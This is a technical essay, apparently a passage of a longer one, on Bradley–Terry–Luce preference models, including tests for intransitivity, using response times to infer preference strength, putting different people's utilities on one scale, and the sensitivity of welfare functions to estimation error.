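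Suppose a person prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, each 75% of the time. No utility vector can represent this cycle. Every option wins half its comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry–Luce (BTL) fit gives all three the same score, as it would for someone who answered by tossing a coin. With 2,000 questions per pair, the 95% interval for each gap between scores would be 0 ± 0.07, which looks like precise evidence of indifference. The scores also depend on which options are in the survey. If we add a copy of z, y has two rivals it usually beats and gets the highest score.

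A strong cycle is visible in the fit, because the model predicts 50% where the person chooses 75%. With 20 questions per pair, chance would produce a discrepancy this large only about once in 10,000 surveys.

Researchers still dispute whether Tversky's participants really had cyclical preferences. Tversky tested *weak stochastic transitivity*, the condition that if a person usually chooses x over y and y over z, they also usually choose x over z. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne re-analysed the data with a test designed for conditions of this kind and found a significant violation for only one of the eight people. A Bayesian re-analysis in 2006 concluded that the data did violate the condition.

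Regenwetter and colleagues raised a different objection in 2010 and 2011, that a person might have a transitive ranking at every moment but switch between rankings. If xyz, yzx and zxy are equally likely, the person will choose x over y two thirds of the time, and likewise y over z and z over x. The equal scores from a BTL fit would then be a reasonable summary of their average preferences. But this explanation requires P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) to be at most 1, so it can't account for the 75% cycle, which gives 1.25.

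Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, use response times to help distinguish nontransitive preferences from noise. People tend to answer slowly when they are close to indifferent, so a cycle caused by noise should usually include at least one slow choice. In two existing datasets on gambles, participants violated weak stochastic transitivity in 21% and 15% of the possible cycles. All the choices were fast in 54% of the violations in the first dataset and 90% in the second. This check is rough because careless people also answer quickly, but the paper also develops a stricter test and concludes that a substantial share of the violations are genuine. In one common pattern, the reverse of Tversky's, people repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, then gave up the accumulated improvement in the chance for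 a much larger prize.

Other experiments suggest that cycles depend heavily on the options. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, built lotteries for which cycles could be the most common pattern. They started from the fact that three lotteries can form a cycle in which each will probably pay more than the next. For example, suppose the first pays 2, 4 or 9 with equal chances, the second 1, 6 or 8, and the third 3, 5 or 7. The first pays more than the second, the second more than the third, and the third more than the first, each with probability 5/9. Someone who picks whichever lottery will probably pay more therefore chooses in a cycle.

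By contrast, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, tailored the questions to each participant and found very little evidence of intransitive cycles. *Risky decision making* tested whether people produce cycles by simplifying gambles, and found few if any participants with truly intransitive preferences. The BTL model's assumption of a single utility scale therefore seems reasonable for many surveys, but it needs checking when people must trade off two features and can easily overlook small differences in one of them.

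### Order, fatigue and presentation

People may favour whichever option they see first. If this adds 1 to the first option's logit score and A always comes first, the bias adds 1 to the fitted gap between A and B, and analysts cannot tell it apart from a preference using the answers alone. Randomising the order removes the systematic advantage but leaves some error. For person 3, the chance of choosing B over A is 92% when B comes first and 62% when A does. The average is 77%, which implies a gap of 1.23 instead of the true 1.5. A better solution is to record the order and estimate the advantage as one extra unknown, as sports analysts do for home advantage.

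Tired people may stop reading and answer at random. If person 3 does this on 10% of questions, they choose B over A 79% of the time and C over A 91% of the time. With unlimited answers, the fit gives a gap of 1.22 between neighbouring options instead of 1.5. B is still halfway between A and C, but the scale has shrunk, so person 3 seems to care less than they do. The fitted model's predictions differ from the actual choice probabilities by only about one percentage point, so we would need roughly 1,800 questions per pair to have an 80% chance of detecting the problem. Random answers also cap the gap we can observe between two options. At this rate, even someone with an overwhelming preference would choose their favourite only 95% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 2.94.

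The way an option is described can also change its estimated utility. *Risky decision making* compares two gambles. The first pays $96 with a 90% chance, $14 with a 5% chance and $12 with a 5% chance. The second pays $96 with an 85% chance, $90 with a 5% chance and $12 with a 10% chance. The first is better, since its chance of paying at least a given amount is never lower and sometimes higher, but many undergraduates choose the second, perhaps because two of its three prizes are large. A BTL fit would give the worse gamble the higher utility, and if people made the same mistake consistently, the model could fit their choices perfectly.

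In that study, such mistakes became much less common as the experiment went on, and a person's answers were not independent of each other. A single fit averages the early and late preferences, and because it treats the answers as independent, its standard errors are usually too small. Fitting the first and second halves of the survey separately would show whether the scores had changed, but the standard errors in each half would be about 40% larger.

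### When the form of the noise is unknown

We may not know which assumption has failed, because we never observe the noise itself. Suppose that x seems better than y by about 1 unit on 60% of occasions, and worse by about 2 units on the other 40%. The person usually chooses x, but the average difference is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so y has the higher utility on average. The BTL model rules this out by assuming that the noise in the difference is symmetric.

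Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer show in *Time Will Tell* (working paper 2018, journal version 2021) that choice frequencies reveal nothing about which option has the higher utility if the noise averages zero but can otherwise take any form and can differ from pair to pair. Whichever option has the higher utility, some noise of this kind could produce the observed frequencies.

They also show that lopsided noise can arise naturally. Suppose a person chooses between a sure $1 and a 1/20 chance of $20. The utility of an amount is the amount raised to a power α, which varies from day to day with the person's attitude to risk and is equally likely to be anything from 0.4 to 1.4. The person takes the sure dollar whenever α is below 1, which is 60% of the time. But the gamble's utility can exceed the dollar's by as much as 2.31 when α is above 1, while the dollar's advantage never exceeds 0.83. On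 average, the gamble's utility is higher by 0.05.

This example depends on the convention that $1 has a utility of 1 every day. If we instead give $20 a utility of 1 every day, the sure dollar comes out ahead by 0.05. Averaging over someone's changing tastes therefore requires a common scale, much as averaging over people does.

Assumptions about noise have also affected research conclusions. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a study by Buschena and Zilberman, who analysed one set of choices between gambles in two ways. Alternatives to expected utility theory did better when they assumed equal noise for every question, but none did when they let the noise vary.

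### What response times can restore

Response times help because people usually decide faster when the difference between options is larger. Suppose the time depends on the difference the person perceives on that occasion, and let p be the share of questions on which they choose x over y. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that x has at least as high a utility as y if, for every time t,

p × F_x(t) ≥ (1 − p) × F_y(t),

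where F_x(t) is the share of the person's choices of x that took no longer than t, and F_y(t) is the same for y. In other words, whatever time limit we set, the person must have chosen x within it at least as often as y. The proof takes three steps.

1. An answer of x within time t means that the perceived difference in favour of x was at least some amount d. An answer of y within the same time means that the difference in favour of y was at least d. Shorter times correspond to larger values of d.
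2. The condition therefore implies that, for every d, a difference of more than d in favour of x is at least as likely as one in favour of y.
3. The average difference is the integral, over all positive d, of the first probability minus the second. It can't be negative.

The proof requires only that larger utility differences produce faster answers, not a specific formula linking time to utility. In the example with the sure dollar, the fastest choices all favour the gamble, because only the gamble can have a very large advantage. The condition therefore fails for the dollar, so we don't wrongly conclude that the dollar is better, but we don't learn that the gamble is better either. With no time limit, the condition reduces to p being at least one half, so it can confirm the majority choice or leave the question open, but never overturn that choice.

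Checking the condition has little downside for an analyst who accepts the BTL model, because response times always satisfy it in favour of the better option, apart from sampling error, if the noise is symmetric or the drift-diffusion model holds.

If the noise is symmetric, we can also use response times to rank two options that the person never compared directly. When a person usually prefers both x and y to a reference option, we measure the time by which they have chosen each one over the reference in half of all trials comparing the two. The option with the shorter time has the higher utility. We can't use average response times instead, because the relevant percentile of response times depends on how often the person chose each option.

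This method correctly predicted 81% of new choices between snacks. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, then tested it on gambles. They used choices involving a reference gamble to predict the other choices, and compared the method with four standard models of risk-taking.

| Dataset | Repetitions of each pair | Correct with response times | Correct with standard models |
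|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people | 12 in each of 4 conditions | 76% | 55–60% |
| 30 people | 20 | 72% | 51–59% |

The gain is large, but some of it may come from avoiding the standard models' assumption of a particular curve for the utility of money. A BTL fit with a separate score for each gamble would have been a closer comparison. The advantage disappeared when Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani predicted how often people would choose each gamble, which required the stronger assumption that the noise has the same form for every pair. Their method's average error was 21 percentage points in the first dataset and 26 in the second, while at least one standard model did better in each, with errors of 14 and 19 points.

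### Response times as a measure of strength

Researchers who train AI systems on human preferences use response times in a different way. They assume a specific model and gain precision in return. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, with evidence building up at a speed equal to the utility gap. With decision boundaries at plus and minus one half and noise of variance 1 per unit of time, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the BTL model, and

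utility gap = (P − ½) / average response time.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a system that sees only choices cannot adapt to every new person's preferences from examples, and that adding response times removes this obstacle.

The formula also shows how much precision the response times add. If we ask about a pair K times, the variance of the estimated gap is 1 / (K × average response time) when we use the times, compared with 1 / (K P(1 − P)) when we use choices alone.

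| True gap | Questions for a standard error of 0.5, choices only | With response times |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 27 | 19 |
| 3 | 89 | 27 |
| 5 | 602 | 41 |

Response times add no information when someone is indifferent, but they add a lot when someone almost always chooses the same option, because the speed of the answer still shows how strong the preference is. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) likewise finds, in theory and in experiments, that response times help most when preferences are strong.

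These savings are upper limits, because the calculation assumes that the model is exactly right and that we know where the person's boundaries are. Real response times include time spent reading the question and pressing a button, and a cautious person takes longer whatever their preferences. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) presents a fitting method in which small errors in the response-time model do not bias the estimated utilities, though large errors still could.

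Asking people whether an option is "slightly" or "much" better would also give information about how strong their preferences are, without timing their answers. But the painting specialists used a five-point scale so differently from one another that we should expect people to disagree about what "much better" means.

### Estimating the link from the data

The *link function* turns a utility gap into a choice probability. The BTL model assumes a logistic link, but we can also estimate the link along with the scores. In *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, Yamasaki (2026) estimates both in four steps.

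1. Fit the scores with the logistic link.
2. Arrange the pairs by fitted gap. Wherever a wider gap has a lower win rate than a narrower one, replace both rates with their average, and repeat until the rates never fall as the gap widens. These rates form the new link.
3. Refit the scores with the new link.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using held-out data to decide when to stop.

On simulated contests with a non-logistic link, and on football, baseball and tennis results, this procedure often predicted new results better than the BTL model. With plenty of data, the improvement came from replacing the BTL model's incorrect link. With very little data, it came mainly from restraining the extreme scores that a BTL fit produces, which a penalty might also do. Too many rounds made the predictions worse. The refitting problem can also have local maxima, so the procedure may miss the best fit.

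A flexible link also makes utilities harder to measure, because it leaves the spacing of a few options largely undetermined. Person 2 chooses A over B 82% of the time, B over C 62% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. If we know only that wider gaps give higher probabilities, we can conclude that the gap between A and B is wider than the gap between B and C, but not that it is three times as wide. B could be just below the midpoint or barely better than C. We can still conclude that Person 3's options are equally spaced, because 82% for both neighbouring pairs implies equal gaps under any strictly rising link. With more options we can compare more gaps, which narrows the range of possible spacings, but this takes many more answers than one person usually gives.

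An estimated link still assumes that the choice probability depends only on the difference between two scores, so it can't reproduce a cycle of preferences, or the choices of the person who is torn between Paris and Rome but always takes the bonus.

### Testing the fit

The standard test compares the observed number of wins for each pair with the number the model predicts:

G² = 2 × Σ w(a, b) × log(w(a, b) / expected wins of a over b).

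If the model is right and there are enough answers, G² approximately follows a chi-square distribution. Its degrees of freedom are the number of pairs in the survey minus the number of unknown gaps. With three options and three pairs, this is 3 − 2 = 1.

The test needs a lot of data to detect moderate failures. In the earlier example that breaks the product rule, someone chooses B over A, C over B and C over A, each 82% of the time. With unlimited answers, the fit would put B only 1.06 above A, although the choices between those two options alone imply 1.5. With 20 questions per pair, the test has about a one in three chance of detecting the failure. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 67 questions per pair, or 200 in total. Adding up G² across ten such people with 20 questions per pair would detect the failure more than nine times in ten, but we still wouldn't know whose utilities are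 wrong.

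## Putting different people on one scale

Even if the BTL model passes every test and each person has answered enough questions to make sampling error negligible, the data don't determine the offset or the unit of each person's utility scale, because neither affects that person's choices. This doesn't matter when we study people one at a time, but either constant can change the group's choice once we combine their utilities.

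### Shifting one person's zero point

In each row below, we add a constant c to all of person 3's logit scores and leave the scores of persons 1 and 2 unchanged. All the rows describe person 3 equally well.

| c | Average for A, B, C | Product for A, B, C | Minimum for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.83, 2.33, 2.17 | 8, 12.5, 7 | 0.5, 2, 1 |
| 0 | 3, 2.5, 2.33 | 16, 15.6, 8 | 1, 2.5, 1 |
| 2 | 3.67, 3.17, 3 | 48, 28.1, 12 | 3, 2.5, 1 |

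The average ranks A first in every row, because the constant adds c/3 to all three options. Nash welfare ranks A above B if

4 × 4 × (1 + c) > 2.5 × 2.5 × (2.5 + c),

which simplifies to c > −0.04. Subtracting 0.5 therefore switches the choice to B, and adding 2 gives A a wide lead. The minimum ranks A above B once 1 + c exceeds 2.5, so it switches from B to A when c passes 1.5.

The usual fitting convention makes each person's scores average zero, which produces negative scores, but power means need positive utilities, which Pardeshi and colleagues assume. An analyst could add the same constant to everyone's centred scores to make them positive, but the result depends on the constant. B ranks first by Nash welfare if we add 2 (6.7 against 5.5 for A), but A ranks first if we add 10 (1,092 against 967 for B).

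A shift of 2 could also be a real change in well-being. If person 3 were better off by 2 under every option, a policy maker who cares about the worst-off would be right to switch to A. Morreau and Weymark (2016) criticise the standard theory of welfare functions for not distinguishing such a change from a change in the measurement scale, and pairwise choices can't distinguish them either.

### Stretching one person's unit

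Now suppose that person 3 answers λ times as consistently as the others, whose choice consistency is 1. The fit multiplies person 3's utility gaps by λ. To find the effect on the average, we add up the fitted gaps for each pair of options:

A minus B: 1.5 + 1.5 − 1.5λ = 3 − 1.5λ

B minus C: 1.5 + 0.5 − 1.5λ = 2 − 1.5λ

A minus C: 3 + 2 − 3λ = 5 − 3λ.

The first total is positive until λ reaches 2, the second until 4/3, and the third until 5/3. The average therefore ranks A first when λ is below 5/3 and C first when λ is above 5/3, and it never ranks B first.

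At a consistency of 5/3, person 3 would repeat about 90% of their answers, compared with 77% at a consistency of 1. A modest difference in how carefully people answer can therefore change the group's choice, even if everyone's preferences stay as they are in the table. The group's choice changes in the same way if person 3's consistency stays at 1 and that of the other two falls below 0.6.

Nash welfare, by contrast, is sensitive to each person's zero point but not to their scale. If we knew each person's true zero point, multiplying person 3's utilities by λ would multiply every option's product by λ and leave the ranking unchanged. Ranking options by their minimum utility is sensitive to both zero point and scale. With the zero points fixed, the option with the highest minimum changes from B to A once λ exceeds 2.5.

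### Logit scores or Luce scores

Even with both constants settled, we have to decide which score to call the utility. Since the logit score is the logarithm of the Luce score, averaging logit scores gives

(θ₁ + … + θₙ)/n = (log v₁ + … + log vₙ)/n = log[(v₁ × … × vₙ)^(1/n)].

The right-hand side is the logarithm of Nash welfare calculated from the Luce scores. Logarithms preserve order, so the two methods always rank options identically. One analyst could call this ranking utilitarian and another could say it favours balance between people, depending only on which score each called utility. Choosing the score is therefore part of choosing the welfare function.

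The table shows the rankings in the running example if we treat the true utilities as logit scores and take exponentials to get the Luce scores.

| Welfare function | Ranking from logit scores | Ranking from Luce scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average | A, B, C | A, C, B |
| Nash welfare | A, B, C (almost a tie for first) | A, B, C (20.1, 12.2 and 10.3) |
| Minimum | B, then A and C tied | B, then A and C tied |

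The average of the Luce scores puts B last because exponentials magnify high scores, and each of the other options has someone who values it at 4. This ranking also depends on the offsets, since adding more than about 0.65 to person 3's logit scores would put C first. The minimum gives the same ranking for logit and Luce scores because taking exponentials doesn't change who is worst off.

Other power means change too. With Luce scores, B overtakes A when p falls below about −0.46, instead of −0.04 with logit scores. For negative p, the power mean of the Luce scores ranks options by

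−(e^(−γθ₁) + … + e^(−γθₙ)), where γ = −p.

Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call this a *Kolm-Pollak* ordering. Adding the same constant to everyone's logit scores multiplies every term by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. This avoids the problem that arose when we added 2 or 10 to the centred scores. However, we still need to know how one person's offset compares with another's.

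### Which comparisons each rule needs

Amartya Sen developed a general way to study this problem in 1970, and Kevin Roberts extended it in 1980. We list the changes of scale that preserve the available information, then require the group's ranking to stay the same under all of them. The table gives the main results as reported by Roberts in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (2006) and by Blackorby and Bossert. We added a row for Nash welfare. The results assume some technical conditions and that the rule ranks one option above another if everyone prefers the first. All rows but the first also assume that the rule treats people alike.

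| What we can compare | Changes of scale that must not matter | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Only each person's own gains and losses | A separate offset and unit for each person | One person decides |
| Gains and losses between people | A separate offset for each person, but a common unit | The sum |
| Who is better off than whom | Any rising transformation applied to everyone | The utility at one position, such as the worst-off |
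| Gains, losses and who is better off | A common offset and unit | Mainly the sum, or the minimum with ties decided by the next worst-off |
| Everyone's utility relative to a meaningful zero, in a common unit | A common unit | Power means, if utilities are positive |
| Each person's utility relative to their own meaningful zero | A separate unit for each person | Nash welfare, if utilities are positive |

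The first row describes a set of separate BTL fits. These fits give the relative sizes of each person's utility gaps, which a ranking doesn't, but Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem still applies. The theorem assumes that each pair of options is compared without using information about the others, so each person contributes just two numbers to a comparison. A suitable offset and unit can turn any two numbers into any other two in the same order, so only the order can affect the result.

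Roberts also shows that knowing only whose gains and losses are larger may not be enough. Suppose person 3's consistency is 1.2, so that their fitted preference for C over A is 3.6, while persons 1 and 2 prefer A by 3 and 2. The sum favours A. But if we knew only that person 3's gap was the largest, followed by person 1's and then person 2's, the gaps could also be 3.6, 1 and 0.5, and the sum would favour C. If we may use only this order, and only for the two options being compared, the only rule left that isn't a dictatorship counts two people equally and ignores everyone else.

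Some procedures avoid comparing different people's utilities. For example, the Round-Robin procedure that Dang and colleagues use to divide items depends only on which remaining item each person values most. But a group that must choose a single option for everyone usually has to compare its members' utilities.

### Rescaling everyone to the same spread

The most common fix gives every person's utilities the same spread. The *zero-one rule* sets each person's worst option to 0 and best to 1. In the running example, this gives (1, 0.5, 0) for person 1, (1, 0.25, 0) for person 2 and (0, 0.5, 1) for person 3. The totals are 2 for A, 1.25 for B and 1 for C. Person 3's consistency no longer matters, because λ multiplies the gaps and the range by the same factor.

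Sen objected that other rules, such as setting the worst option to 0 and making each person's utilities sum to 1, are just as symmetrical. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* favours a third rule, which gives everyone's utilities the same variance, on the ground that it best captures the idea of an equal say. All three rules rank A first, B second and C third in the example.

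These rules escape the impossibility result by using information about other options, so adding an option can change how the existing ones rank. Suppose we add an option D, worth −4 to persons 1 and 2 and 2.5 to person 3. D has by far the lowest average, so nobody would seriously propose it, but it widens the ranges of persons 1 and 2 to 8, which shrinks the gaps between their other options after rescaling. The zero-one totals become 2 for A, 2.125 for B and 2.375 for C, so C ranks first. The sum and variance rules also switch to C. Whoever draws up the list of options can therefore influence the result without changing anyone's preferences.

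Rescaling afresh for each decision can also produce cycles. With two options, the zero-one rule gives everyone who has a preference a gap of 1, so the rule amounts to a majority vote. If three people rank the options xyz, yzx and zxy, majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* shows that every rescaling method of this kind can produce cycles. It recommends calculating the spread across all the decisions people might face, weighted by how likely they are. That would also reduce the influence of a single option like D, though someone still has to choose which decisions to include.

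Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, give the zero-one rule a clearer foundation. They measure the strength of a preference by the change in the probability of getting one's best option instead of one's worst. Person 3 is indifferent between B and an even chance of C or A, so moving from A to B is worth 0.5 to them. Karni and Weymark add to Harsanyi's axioms the condition that society should be indifferent when two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. The only rule that meets all the conditions is the sum of zero-one utilities.

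Comparing people with this measure depends on the condition about equal strength, and Karni and Weymark acknowledge that using it this way is a normative judgement. The condition treats everyone as equally capable of well-being even if they are not. Suppose person 3 hardly cared about the decision and had true utilities of 2.4, 2.5 and 2.6. The zero-one rule would still give them (0, 0.5, 1). This may be acceptable for a vote, where people who care little still get a full vote, but it is harder to defend as a measure of how much each person would gain or lose.

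The zero-one rule also works badly with Nash welfare and the minimum, because any option that is someone's worst gets a product and a minimum of 0. In the example, this eliminates A and C, so B wins whatever the sizes of the gaps.

### Anchoring on a shared reference

Another approach sets the offsets by adding a reference option, such as keeping the current policy, to everyone's survey and giving it the same utility for everyone. In the example, B would be a perfect reference because all three people value it at 2.5. If we instead chose A and set it to 4 for everyone, person 3's utilities would become 4, 5.5 and 7. Nash welfare and the minimum would both rank A first by a wide margin, because we assumed that A is as good for person 3 as for the others. A good reference has to be worth roughly the same to everyone, and we can't check this from the choices.

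A single reference option doesn't fix the units of each person's scores. With two, we could divide each person's scores by their fitted gap between the references. This cancels the effect of how consistently each person chooses, and adding an option like D makes no difference. We would still have to assume that the gap matters equally to everyone.

In *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) compared people's ethical judgements by giving one step in life satisfaction the same value for everyone. They told 2,068 UK respondents to suppose that raising someone's life satisfaction from 2 to 3 on a ten-point scale was worth 100 units, then asked how important the higher steps were. The median answer for the step from 9 to 10 was 49. Fixing the value of one step removes differences in how people use large and small numbers, but it also assigns the same 100 units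 to a respondent who thinks the step from 2 to 3 is urgent and one who thinks it hardly matters.

The study also assumes that different people's life-satisfaction scores are comparable. Layard and Oparina accept that this is not perfectly true, but argue that the scores must be largely comparable because they correlate substantially with objective circumstances and behaviour. This is good evidence for comparing the averages of large groups, but weaker evidence that two particular people who answer 4 are equally well off, and a welfare function such as the minimum relies on comparisons between individuals.

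Money can serve as an anchor when the options involve it. If a person's utility is a weighted sum of features, dividing each weight by the weight on money converts it to dollars, and choice consistency cancels again. Roberts describes a more general version, which uses the income that would make someone equally well off in a fixed benchmark situation. The numbers are then in the same unit for everyone, but a dollar counts equally whether the person is rich or poor.

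The economist Yew-Kwang Ng defends counting a dollar equally in individual decisions, whoever gains or loses it, and using taxes to promote equality. In one of his examples, a project gains the rich $8 million and costs the poor $5 million. If the government then taxes the rich an extra $7 million and gives the poor $6 million, both groups end up $1 million ahead. Both gain only if the transfer actually happens. Ng also accepts that setting the right amount of redistribution still requires comparing people's utilities.

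### Counting just-noticeable differences

Psychologists define a *just-noticeable difference* (JND) as the smallest difference that a person detects with some fixed probability, usually 75%. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed using it as a common unit of utility: "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable."

An analyst who averages unadjusted BTL scores does almost exactly this. Person i chooses the better of two options 75% of the time when the odds are 3 to 1, so

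λᵢ × (utility gap) = log 3 ≈ 1.10.

Person i's JND, in units of their own utility, is therefore 1.10/λᵢ. A utility gap measured in JNDs is λᵢ × (utility gap)/1.10, which is the gap in logit scores divided by 1.10. This divisor is the same for everyone, so averaging logit scores ranks options the same way as averaging utilities measured in JNDs. A threshold other than 75% would change only the common divisor.

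Setting λ to 1 for everyone therefore gives everyone's JNDs equal weight when we average their scores. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) argue in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* that using even an unweighted average means taking a position on how to distribute value. In the example with λ = 5/3, person 3 prefers C to A by 4.5 JNDs, which exactly balances the other two people's combined preference for A. Someone who accepts Edgeworth's proposal would regard the switch to C above that point as correct.

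*Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) gives a formal defence of the proposal. It assumes that a person strictly prefers x to y only if the difference in utility exceeds that person's threshold, δᵢ. A person may therefore be indifferent between two cups of coffee that differ by one grain of sugar, but prefer one of two cups that differ by a thousand grains. Society has its own threshold, δ₀. The main condition, *Consistency*, says that if only one person's goods change, society prefers the change exactly when that person does.

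1. Improve one person's goods by exactly one JND and leave everyone else's alone. Social welfare must rise by exactly δ₀. If it rose by less, society would overlook some changes that the person notices. If it rose by more, society would react to changes that the person can't detect.
2. The same is true for every other person, whatever the rest of the group has.
3. One JND therefore adds the same amount to social welfare whoever receives it. Counting the steps gives

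social welfare = constant + Σ (δ₀/δᵢ) × uᵢ.

The sum is exact only between allocations that differ by whole numbers of JNDs. Argenziano and Gilboa suggest that a series of ever lower thresholds would fill the gaps. This would bring the theory closer to the BTL model, where even a tiny utility difference slightly changes the choice probability.

Ng (1975), in *Bentham or Bergson?*, had derived the same sum from a different condition, under which x is better for society than y if nobody prefers y and about half the people or more prefer x. Argenziano and Gilboa object that this condition already relies on counting people, and that it lets society take a cent from someone who doesn't notice and give it to someone who does. Ng replies that their own sum would approve the same transfer, provided it had no other costs. Ng also notes that Consistency covers only changes to one person's private goods,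 and assumes that nobody cares about anyone else's. Options such as A, B and C affect several people at once, so we would need Ng's broader version, which holds other people's utilities fixed instead of their goods.

JNDs have some intuitive appeal as a unit. A disabled driver is likely to notice every extra 100 metres between the car park and the door, while another driver might not. A person with no food would notice ten cents' worth of bread, but someone who spends $500 a day would probably not notice another dollar. In both cases, counting JNDs favours the person we expect to benefit more. It requires no information beyond people's choices and no judgement about whether one person's misery is as bad as another's.

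The main objection is that people who notice finer differences don't necessarily feel more strongly about them. Argenziano and Gilboa consider two people sharing a fine wine and an ordinary one. The connoisseur can detect many steps in quality between them and the novice can't, so the connoisseur gets the better bottle if the aim is to maximise total JNDs. They reply that this allocation seems unfair because the novice could learn to taste the difference. In a two-period model where drinking good wine refines a person's taste, maximising total JNDs can mean giving the novice some of the good wine at first.

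That reply covers only differences that experience would remove, so it doesn't help someone who will never discriminate finely but enjoys the wine just as much. Ng proposes measuring just perceivable increments of happiness instead of perceivable differences between the goods. An expert who can tell two wines apart but enjoys them equally would then gain nothing from the better one. However, choices alone can't measure these increments, because an expert with a slight but definite preference may choose as consistently as someone who cares a great deal.

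The objection is stronger for survey data, where consistency also reflects attention, fatigue and how well someone understands the questions. If person 3 answered a tenth of the questions at random, for example, their fitted gaps would shrink, and their influence on the average would fall by about a fifth. Edgeworth's argument doesn't justify giving a tired respondent less weight. The case for JNDs concerns the limits of what people can discern when they are trying, so an analyst who relies on it should first remove as much careless answering as possible.

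A better argument for measuring utility by logit scores rather than Luce scores draws on Weber's law, a finding about perception that Argenziano and Gilboa discuss in another paper. The law implies that JNDs are constant on a logarithmic scale. In the BTL model, one JND always adds 1.10 to the logit score but triples the Luce score. Anyone who treats JNDs as equal steps in utility should therefore use logit scores, although this doesn't show that the steps matter equally for different people.

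### Conclusions that survive uncertainty about the scale

Every method of putting different people's utilities on one scale relies on an ethical judgement or an assumption that can't be tested against their choices. If several experts make the judgement, combining their opinions is another aggregation problem. Roberts (1996), in *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility*, shows that if the opinions compare only levels and differences of utility, any method of combining them that meets some mild conditions must adopt one expert's opinion.

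We can still draw some conclusions without knowing the scale exactly. Sen observed that we can accept that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans lost, even without a precise unit. His method, *partial comparability*, sets limits on how much people's units can differ and ranks one option above another only if its total utility is higher for every combination of units within those limits.

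In the running example, A does worst against C when person 3's unit is as large as possible compared with the other two, so we can use the thresholds we found for λ. If nobody's unit could be as much as 5/3 times anyone else's, A has the highest sum. If the limit is 4/3, the whole ranking is certain.

We can do the same for offsets. Under the minimum, B stays first if we shift person 3's zero point by less than 1.5 in either direction. Under Nash welfare, lowering person 3's scores by 0.04 is enough to put B above A, so no realistic method of matching zero points could determine which is better.

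## How welfare functions pass on errors in utilities

Even when everyone's fitted utilities share a unit and a zero point, sampling error remains, and its effect on the group's score depends on the welfare function. If we overestimate person 3's utility for A by 0.1, A's score rises by about 0.03 under the average, 0.08 under Nash welfare and 0.1 under the minimum. Each score is a *plug-in estimate*, which means that we put the fitted utilities into the formula in place of the true ones.

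### The sensitivity formula

The sensitivity of a power mean M to person i's utility is its derivative, which we can find in three steps.

1. Write S = w₁u₁ᵖ + … + wₙuₙᵖ, so that M = S^(1/p).
2. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to uᵢ is (1/p) × S^(1/p − 1) × p wᵢ uᵢ^(p−1).
3. The two factors of p cancel, and S^(1/p − 1) equals M^(1−p). This gives

   sensitivity to person i = wᵢ (uᵢ/M)^(p−1).

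The formula also holds at p = 0, where differentiating log M = Σ wᵢ log uᵢ gives ∂M/∂uᵢ = wᵢM/uᵢ. The results for option A, whose utilities are 4, 4 and 1, are as follows.

| Welfare function | Score for A | Sensitivity to person 1 or 2 | Sensitivity to person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (p = 1) | 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| p = 0.5 | 2.78 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Nash welfare (p = 0) | 2.52 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
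| p = −1 | 2 | 0.08 | 1.33 |
| Minimum | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At p = 1 the exponent is zero, so each person's sensitivity equals their weight. When p is below 1, the exponent is negative, and errors matter more for people whose utility is below M. Under B, where everyone has a utility of 2.5, each person's sensitivity is 0.33 for every finite p. The same errors in utilities therefore cause a larger error in A's Nash welfare than in B's.

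How large the sensitivity can get depends on p. For negative p, M is at most wᵢ^(1/p) × uᵢ, so by the formula the sensitivity is at most wᵢ^(1/p). With three equally weighted people, this limit is 3 at p = −1 and about 59,000 at p = −0.1. For 0 ≤ p < 1, the sensitivity has no limit. For example, if person 3's utility for A were 0.01 instead of 1, the sensitivity of Nash welfare to it would be 18, and it would keep growing as the utility approached zero.

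### Utilities near zero

In the 2021 paper that characterised the power means, Cousins shows how this affects the amount of data we need. Suppose one person always gets a utility of 1 from an option, and another gets 1 with some unknown probability q and 0 otherwise. The Nash welfare of their expected utilities is √q. If all our observations of the second person are zeros, q could be 0 or small but positive. To estimate √q to within 0.01, we have to tell q = 0 from a q just above 0.0004, and at that rate it takes about 7,500 observations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one utility of 1. Estimating the average utility to within 0.01 only requires telling q = 0 from a q just above 0.04, which takes about 73 observations.

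Giving the second person less weight makes the problem worse. With weight w, Nash welfare is q^w, which rises even more steeply from zero. If w is 0.1 and we accept an error of 0.1, we have to detect a q of about one in ten million, which takes about 29 million observations. No fixed number of observations is enough for every weight, because the number needed grows without limit as w approaches zero.

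The matching measure of harm, which Cousins calls *malfare*, avoids this. It applies a power mean with p of at least 1 to people's losses, so it gives most emphasis to the largest loss. The exponent in the sensitivity formula is then zero or positive, and the sensitivity never exceeds 1. If losses range from 0 to 1 and we have m observations for each of g people, then with probability 1 − δ the error in malfare is at most

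√(log(2g/δ) / (2m)),

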